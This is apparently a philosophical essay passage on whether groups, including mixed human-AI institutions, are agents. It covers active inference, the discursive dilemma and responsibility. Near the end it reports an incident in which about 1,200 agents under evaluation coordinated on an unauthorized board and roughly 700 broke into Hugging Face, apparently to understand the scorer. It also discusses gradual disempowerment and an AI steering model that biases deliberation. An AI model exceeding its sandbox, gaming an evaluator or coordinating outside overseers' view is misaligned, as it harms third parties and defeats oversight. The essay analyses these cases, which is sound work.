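A complete model of every member would predict whatever the group did, so a group-level model can't predict better. It could still be a discovery if it predicted the group's behaviour from far fewer facts, or kept working when the members changed. To show this, researchers would have to compare it with an equally simple model of the individual members.

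Suppose researchers model 1,000 decisions by a council. A group-level model with three adjustable numbers has a log-likelihood of −620, where values closer to zero mean a better fit. An individual-level model with 200 adjustable numbers fits better, at −480. A common correction for complexity subtracts about 3.45 for each adjustable number, which leaves −630 for the group-level model and −1,171 for the individual-level one. The group-level model's better score doesn't establish that the council acts as a single agent, because the individual-level model may have more adjustable numbers than it needs. If all the councillors follow one simple rule, an individual-level model might also need only three. If that model scored −600 before the correction, it would score −610 afterwards, which is better than the group-level model's −630.

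The group-level model should also succeed on data not used to build it. For a council, researchers could publish the coarse-graining, the update rule and all fitted numbers before the next election, then predict the new members' decisions. If the model still worked after half the councillors had left, it would have captured something about the institution that a detailed model of the old members would miss. A model that had to be refitted after every election would look more like a summary of the people in office.

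Interventions are particularly useful when they change the members' beliefs without changing the proposed group belief. Suppose private briefings triple Clara's odds of a flood and cut Dev's to a third. Both councillors are now at 0.25, and the geometric mean of their odds is the same as before. If the council acts on that mean, its response to a high reading shouldn't change. But suppose Dev chairs the council and opens the sluice whenever his own belief exceeds 0.7. Without the briefings, a high reading would have raised his belief to 0.82. Now it raises it only to 0.6, so the sluice stays shut, which shows that Dev's belief controlled the sluice and the proposed group belief didn't.

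Researchers could also change the group-level quantity itself. On a trading platform that used play money, they could double the number of followers displayed for a randomly chosen trader. If users treat the display as the current popularity and follow the social sampling rule with η = 0.51, this should initially double the trader's chance of attracting the next user relative to an equally successful rival. If users' choices determine popularity from then on, about 17 days on which this trader loses money and the rival makes money should cancel the advantage. Such a specific prediction could easily fail, so its success would support the rule and the way it spreads information through the population, but would not show that the population was an agent.

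### Whether a flexible model can fit anything

A sceptic might reasonably object that these tests don't help, because one can always find beliefs and preferences that make a group's behaviour look rational. Suppose a council opens its sluice at a cost of 50, which prevents any flood damage. It might believe that a flood has a probability of 0.6 and would cause damage of 100, or that the probability is 0.3 and the damage would be 200. The expected damage is 60 in both cases, so opening the sluice makes sense under either model, and we can't tell from the decision which is right.

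But the models differ once the council gets new evidence. In the model that starts at 0.6, a high reading raises the probability of a flood to 0.87 and the expected damage to 87. In the model that starts at 0.3, it raises them to 0.66 and 132. If opening the sluice now costs 100, only the second model predicts that the council will open it. A researcher who has committed to one model can therefore be wrong. The sceptic's objection succeeds against a researcher who changes the probability or the damage after seeing what the council does.

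Another useful test is to fit the same model to sham groups, made up of people who have never dealt with one another, such as the two strangers who read the same gauge online. If a model predicted the decisions of real councils but did much worse on the combined votes of people from different towns, that would be evidence that the members' interactions mattered.

Heins says that, with the model and its parameters fixed, three kinds of failure would count against the account of the fish school: systematic errors in the direction of the gradient, uncertainty that doesn't track the size of the errors, and wrong predictions about how the school moves when conditions change. The school-level posterior is overconfident, which already looks like the second kind of failure. The correspondence test can't go ahead yet, because Heins's calculation carries information forward from one moment to the next,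 and no one has yet identified a physical feature of the school that could store the belief in the same way.

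## What would follow for institutions made up of people and AI systems

A group's belief is easier to examine in an institution that runs partly on software than in a school of fish. The institution's designers can store the belief in a file, which researchers can read before and after new evidence arrives. Some proponents of active inference want to build collectives of people and AI systems that reason together in this way.

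### Designs for a shared intelligence

In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), Friston, Ramstead and colleagues propose a network of people, robots, sensors and AI systems that pass beliefs to one another. Everyone on the paper lists an affiliation with the research lab of VERSES, an AI company. Their main illustration is an elephant in a dark room. Someone alone with it feels a tail, some legs and then a trunk, and works out what the animal is. Six friends who each touch a different part can work it out sooner by talking. Unlike a single brain, the friends must already share the idea of a trunk and a word for it. AI systems would likewise have to share parts of a generative model with each other and with people.

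The messages in this network would carry probabilities, so that the receiver knows how sure the sender is. They would also include their origin and the shared variable they concern. Without the origin, a receiver could count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has an infection with probability 0.1, and a nurse notices a sign that triples the odds. The probability should rise to 0.25. But if the doctor hears about the sign from the nurse and again from an AI assistant that the nurse has told, and treats the two reports as separate observations, the doctor's estimate will rise to 0.5.

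It is less clear whether the network as a whole would be an agent. Friston and colleagues expect a form of super-intelligence to emerge from the members' interactions, but they call it "an open question" whether this would involve a new collective mind. They also think everything that exists, even a rock, can be described as performing inference, though they don't count a rock as an agent. The network would minimize free energy in that sense, but a designer couldn't use this to predict anything about what it would do.

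Their roadmap lists the theory of shared intelligence as established and a working demonstration as "aspirational", and allows eight years for this stage. One of the four works it cites for the theory is the spin-glass study, which concluded that its network of active-inference agents was not itself an active-inference agent. Another is the simulation of eight cells that all start with the plan of the whole. The theory is therefore less settled than the roadmap suggests, at least if shared intelligence is meant to include a collective that acts.

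*CogNarr Ecosystem* (Boik, 2024) treats the group as an agent from the start. CogNarr is a design for online deliberation among thousands or even millions of people, which Boik describes as incomplete and still in incubation. Each member would explain a problem in short passages. Software would turn these into a "story graph", a network of linked statements that both people and computers can read, and infer from it what the member expects to happen. Members would then compare their accounts and revise them over several rounds. The group would choose its own decision rule, such as majority vote or ranked choice.

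Boik views such a group as an organism that senses, remembers, learns and acts, and applies active inference to it directly. The design doesn't depend on this view, because someone who saw the group as many people sharing a filing system could build the same software. CogNarr might also help settle whether the view is correct, because it could record everyone's beliefs before and after each round, which the correspondence test requires.

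Boik suggests that later versions could use an active-inference model to steer a group towards a well-supported decision, provided that the steering is transparent. This extension deserves more caution because the model would have preferences of its own. Suppose 45 per cent of a town's residents favour a bridge, 40 per cent favour a tunnel and the rest are undecided. If the model prefers broad agreement, it can get there fastest by showing the undecided residents the case for the bridge. The bridge might then win with 60 per cent, although nobody set out to promote it. An observer could easily attribute the result to the town's preference for a bridge rather than the model's preference for agreement.

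### A group that disagrees with all its members

In the main rival account of group agency, List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue that some organized groups are agents over and above the people who compose them. On their account, a group is an agent if it represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on those goals in light of its representations. It needs neither free energy nor a Markov blanket. Firms, courts and states are typical group agents. The account excludes a crowd of pedestrians, and List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, also excludes workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

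List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, accepts that even a thermostat can meet these conditions, since it registers the temperature, has a target and acts to reach it. The interesting claim is that a group's representations and goals can differ from those of its members. The main argument for this is the discursive dilemma, a problem that arises when a group votes on several connected questions.

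List illustrates it with three judges, but it could arise as easily in a hospital. Suppose two doctors, Ines and Omar, sit on a committee with an AI system that has a vote. Under the hospital's rules, it should adopt a new drug if and only if the drug is effective, safe and affordable.

| Member | Effective? | Safe? | Affordable? | Adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Omar | Yes | No | Yes | No |
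| AI system | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A committee that settled every question by majority would contradict itself, because it would say that the drug meets all three requirements and that the hospital shouldn't adopt it. To be consistent, it has to stop following the majority on at least one question. It could vote only on adoption, ignoring the reasons, and reject the drug. Or it could vote on the three requirements and draw the conclusion from the results, but then it would adopt a drug that every member would reject.

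The dilemma can also arise when a majority supports a conclusion but no majority supports any one ground for it. In an example from Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, a court must order a retrial if there was either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only the first, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, but only one accepts each ground.

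Cases like the hospital's are uncommon, but not extremely rare. If each member were equally likely to say yes or no to each question, the two procedures would give different results about 8 per cent of the time, and the committee would overrule a unanimous membership about 1 per cent of the time.

Defenders of group agency conclude that the hospital's view about adopting the drug belongs to the hospital. If all three members had instead thought the drug effective and affordable but unsafe, they would still have unanimously opposed adopting it, and the hospital would have rejected it. So the members' opinions about adoption don't determine the hospital's. As List explains, the members' attitudes as a whole do determine the group's attitudes, but not question by question.

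This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because anyone who knows the members' nine answers and the voting rule can predict what the hospital will do without assuming that it believes anything. List also argues that if we can't explain a collective's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think that it is one. He points to economists, who model firms as maximizing profit, and to theorists of international relations, who model states as pursuing their interests. But a simplification can be useful without being indispensable, and the members' answers and the voting rule fully explain the committee's verdict.

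The group-level description can even give the wrong prediction. Suppose Ines wants the hospital to reject the drug and sees that the committee is about to adopt it. She thinks the drug is effective, but if she votes that it isn't, the majority on that question changes and the hospital rejects the drug. The hospital's official view is then that the drug doesn't work, although two of the committee's three members think it does. Predicting this requires knowing what Ines wants and that she understands the rule. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, is among the critics of List and Pettit's realism. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of whether the dilemma commits social science to group minds. It finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, and concludes that the dilemma matters for the design of institutions rather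 than for what exists.

An institution can also qualify as an agent under List and Pettit's account but not under the free-energy literature's claim about group agents. A growing firm whose staff gossip with its customers may have no steady state and no clean statistical boundary. It could still keep accounts, set targets and act on them, which is all List and Pettit require. A collective that acted on its own generative model would probably qualify under both, since such a model includes both preferences and an estimate of the world.

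List suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. He notes that people are the parts of a group agent, whereas they usually only design and operate an AI system. In the hospital, the AI system is also a part of the group agent, because the committee's conclusions depend on the AI system's votes just as they depend on the doctors' votes.

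### What to change when the whole goes wrong

In AI research, "alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Even if the hospital's AI system were perfectly aligned, voted honestly, cared only about the patients and agreed with both doctors about the final decision, the hospital would still adopt a drug that all three would reject. If an institution has preferences of its own, aligning each member, human or AI, does not determine what the institution pursues.

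An institution also doesn't have to be an agent to pursue something its members don't want. Suppose a research fund sends every proposal to five reviewers (three people and two AI systems) and pays only if all five approve. Each reviewer approves 95 per cent of routine proposals and 80 per cent of unusual ones. If they decide independently, the fund supports 77 per cent of the routine proposals but only 33 per cent of the unusual ones. Someone who saw only these decisions would think the fund disliked unusual research far more than any reviewer does.

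Retraining the two AI systems to approve 90 per cent of unusual proposals would raise the share of these proposals that the fund supports to 41 per cent. If the fund instead kept its reviewers unchanged and required only three approvals out of five, it would support 94 per cent of unusual proposals and nearly all the routine ones. The designer can find this remedy by examining members, rules and incentives, as an individualist already would.

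The two views lead to different predictions about what happens next. If the fund has an aim of its own, such as avoiding embarrassing failures, it should find other ways to pursue that aim, perhaps by adding forms, interviews and informal vetoes until the share of unusual proposals falls again. This would be evidence for a group agent only if it continued after the managers and reviewers had been replaced, and if none of them stood to gain from it. Otherwise their own caution would be enough to explain it.

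Proposals to build agents out of other agents raise a related problem. De Vries hopes engineers can assemble large systems from small active-inference agents, using the same method at every scale. The engineers would write each small agent's preferences into its model. But they wouldn't write the collective's preferences anywhere, because the collective's behaviour moves towards whatever is most probable in its own steady state.

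Suppose two hospital wards each have an AI scheduler that tries to keep two more beds in reserve than the other ward, up to a limit of 20. One ward reserves 7 beds, the other reserves 9, the first goes up to 11, and so on until both reserve 20 and stay there. Neither scheduler achieves a two-bed lead, and the hospital turns patients away. In the language of the free-energy principle, the pair now "expects" and so "prefers" full reserves. This preference comes from two conflicting incentives, not from a collective mind. Giving the wards one shared reserve would remove the conflict.

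De Vries also expects collectives to respond more predictably as they grow, because random fluctuations average out. This may not hold for institutions whose members disagree, since conflicting preferences made groups less consistent in simulations by Waade and colleagues.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a whole society could stop serving people even if no AI system tried to seize power. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, and votes and consumer choices may lose much of their influence. These effects could reinforce each other, for example if firms that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to change the laws.

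For example, suppose a city raises 80 of every 100 units of revenue from taxes on wages. Closing a clinic would save 5 units, but more people would be too ill to work, and wage taxes would fall by a tenth. The city would lose 8 units to save 5, so it keeps the clinic open. Later, AI-run businesses provide most of the revenue, and wage taxes bring in only 20 units. Closing the clinic would now lose the city 2 units and still save 5. A city that considers only its budget will close the clinic, even though no official or AI system has changed its values.

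This argument doesn't require the city to be an agent, and the city in the example isn't one in any interesting sense. The argument is also a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate how far laws and constitutions can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But it exposes a weakness in the case for shared intelligence. Friston and colleagues say that their network must safeguard people's individuality because the network can emerge only from members with different knowledge and experience. AI systems with different sensors and histories could also supply that diversity, and the mathematics doesn't require the members to be human. If people no longer influenced the network, they would become part of its surroundings, and it could go on minimizing free energy without them.

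### Who answers for what the group does

Suppose the hospital adopts the drug and it harms patients. Ines, Omar and the designers of the AI system can all truthfully say that their side opposed it. List calls this a responsibility gap. The standard example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts held nobody responsible to an extent that seemed to match the harm.

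One solution is to hold the company responsible as well as its staff. List warns that we can't infer that a group is responsible just because a gap in responsibility would be unwelcome. If a freak coincidence causes a stampede in a town centre, the crowd isn't responsible as a group, and there may be no one to blame. He therefore sets three conditions for holding a group responsible, which develop those he and Pettit gave in 2011. The group must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and be guided by them, have access to the information those judgements require, and have control over its choices.

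Minimizing free energy does not by itself meet any of these conditions. A criminal gang that has lasted for decades fits the principle as well as a hospital does, so a low free energy has no bearing on whether a system's conduct is right. A system receives signals through its Markov blanket, but those signals may not include the information it needs to judge its own conduct. Nor does the principle require control, since it also applies to a pebble, which doesn't choose anything. A council that plans by expected free energy does compare courses of action, but it could do so without considering whether they are permissible.

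Responsibility does not require a steady state either. The board of a firm that collapsed after one chaotic year could still have understood the risks, discussed whether it was wrong to take them and gone ahead. A court deciding whether the firm was responsible would need the minutes of the board's meetings but would not need to know the firm's free energy.

Holding the group responsible doesn't excuse the individuals in it. According to List, people may be responsible if they knowingly and voluntarily carried out the group's decision, authorized it or designed the organization. In the hospital, this would include whoever decided to have the committee vote on the requirements and not on the conclusion. List assigns similar roles to an AI system's operators, its owners and regulators, and its designers.

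He also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone else has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's article, objects that the first option demands too much of the technology and that there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It adds that a liability agreement can plausibly fill a gap only if it relies on an independently justified judgement of group responsibility. This seems right for the hospital. Agreeing to pay for any harm its AI system causes wouldn't show that the hospital deserved blame, any more than an insurer deserves blame for the accidents it covers.

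### Whether a group can have interests

A group might be responsible for what it does even if no one owes it anything for its own sake. Philosophers usually say that others have duties to a being if it has interests. Some base interests on the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, some on desires, and some on whether things can go well or badly for the being, as they can for a tree even if it feels nothing.

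Minimizing free energy doesn't establish any of these. Writers on the principle often call systems "sentient", but Friston and colleagues explain that they use the word to mean responsive to sensory impressions, not conscious. The "preferences" in the mathematics are probabilities, and a rock can have a high probability of staying solid without wanting to. Minimizing free energy comes closest to meeting the third test, because many living things benefit from keeping themselves going. But a government department can outlive its purpose by decades without benefiting from its survival. To show that persistence matters morally, we would need a further argument that the thing persisting can benefit from it.

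In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a contrary case that doesn't depend on free energy. He argues that anyone who thinks consciousness is a product of physical organization should probably accept that the United States is conscious. He imagines intelligent aliens whose brains are spread across detachable limbs that exchange signals, and others whose heads contain colonies of insects instead of neurons. If these creatures behaved as intelligently as we do, it would seem prejudiced to deny them consciousness because their parts were scattered or were animals themselves. The United States also has scattered parts that are animals, and they exchange enormous amounts of information. The country as a whole responds to threats, pursues goals and monitors itself.

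One could avoid Schwitzgebel's conclusion by giving up materialism, or by adopting a rule that a conscious being can't have conscious beings as parts. His example of an alien with insects in its head is meant to make that rule look arbitrary. A better reply might be that the United States is much less unified than the aliens. Often only a few hundred officials "respond" to a threat, while the rest of the country carries on as before. Whether this difference matters depends on what consciousness requires, and materialists don't agree about that. If Schwitzgebel is right, an institution made up of people and AI systems could also be conscious because of how it processes information and behaves, but we still couldn't learn anything about its interests from its free energy.

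The law can give a group rights without settling any of this. A company's right to own property makes it easier for people to trade with it, which is reason enough for the right even if nothing can be good or bad for the company itself. List thinks corporations and some AI systems might qualify for limited rights and legal personhood. He would consider a stronger moral status for AI systems that were conscious, but he regards this as very hypothetical.

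### Two cases from 2026

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. The figure is for August and covers work under human supervision. In February, it was less than 1 per cent. Anthropic also wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had produced more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May.

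These figures are Anthropic's own, and the company acknowledges that it used its own models to rate who led the work. If the raters wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people had led, the true share in August would be about 18 per cent. A constant error of that size can't explain the rise, because it would have put February's figure at 10 per cent or more. But an error that grew over the period, for instance because the raters or the type of work changed, could explain part of it.

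On List and Pettit's account, Anthropic, like most firms, was probably already a group agent before these changes, because it had records, objectives and the means to act on them. The new figures concern who does the work. They are not evidence that the AI agents collectively have objectives that differ from the company's, or that the company's own objectives have changed. They also provide little support for the free-energy version of the claim, because a share that rises from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is not in a steady state, and nobody has looked for a Markov blanket around the company or its agents.

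The figures are more relevant to the worry about human participation, but they don't measure it directly. If every project still needed a person's approval, people could stop the research by withdrawing, even if Claude led nearly all of it. Without that requirement, they might have little influence even over work they nominally led. To test the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, researchers would need to know what happens to the work when people refuse to take part.

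The second case looks more like a collective acting by itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

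The agents clearly acted on the world outside them. The board may also have served as a shared representation, if it held information that no agent had alone and if changing it would have changed what they did. Whether the group had a goal of its own is harder to establish. All the agents were in an evaluation, so each could have wanted to understand the scorer for its own reasons. If so, they resemble List's strikers, who cooperate without forming a new agent. About 500 agents didn't join in, and the published figures don't show that the 1,200 had any procedure for making a decision that counted as everyone's.

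The incident also shows how easily someone can draw a boundary in the wrong place. The evaluators set up their arrangements as if each agent were separate from the others, and didn't account for the board as a channel between them. A researcher could draw a larger boundary around all the agents and the board, but would have to check that it didn't leave out some other channel. The attack lasted about three days, too short to establish a steady state.

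Agents that run on the same model can behave alike without influencing each other, so a comparison with agents that had no board would help to separate the possible explanations. If a tenth of isolated agents attempted the same thing, we would expect about 120 attackers among 1,200, and 700 would suggest that the messages had recruited many of the rest. If more than half of the isolated agents attempted it, the board might have added little except coordination.

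Even strong influence would not make the 1,200 agents a single agent, but it would affect how to prevent another incident. Testing agents one at a time could miss behaviour that appears only when they communicate, so evaluators would also have to monitor the channels between them. If the collective also had a goal of its own, removing the most active agents wouldn't be enough, because others would probably take over their roles and pursue the same goal. Researchers could test this in a sealed simulation.

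METR's figures provide no evidence that the agents as a group could judge whether the attack was wrong and be guided by that judgement. On List's approach, the first candidates for responsibility are therefore the people and organizations that designed, authorized and ran the evaluation. How much responsibility they bear depends on what they knew and what precautions they took. List doesn't think that unpredictability alone absolves the makers and operators of an AI system, so on his view, failing to foresee what the agents would do together wouldn't by itself excuse them.
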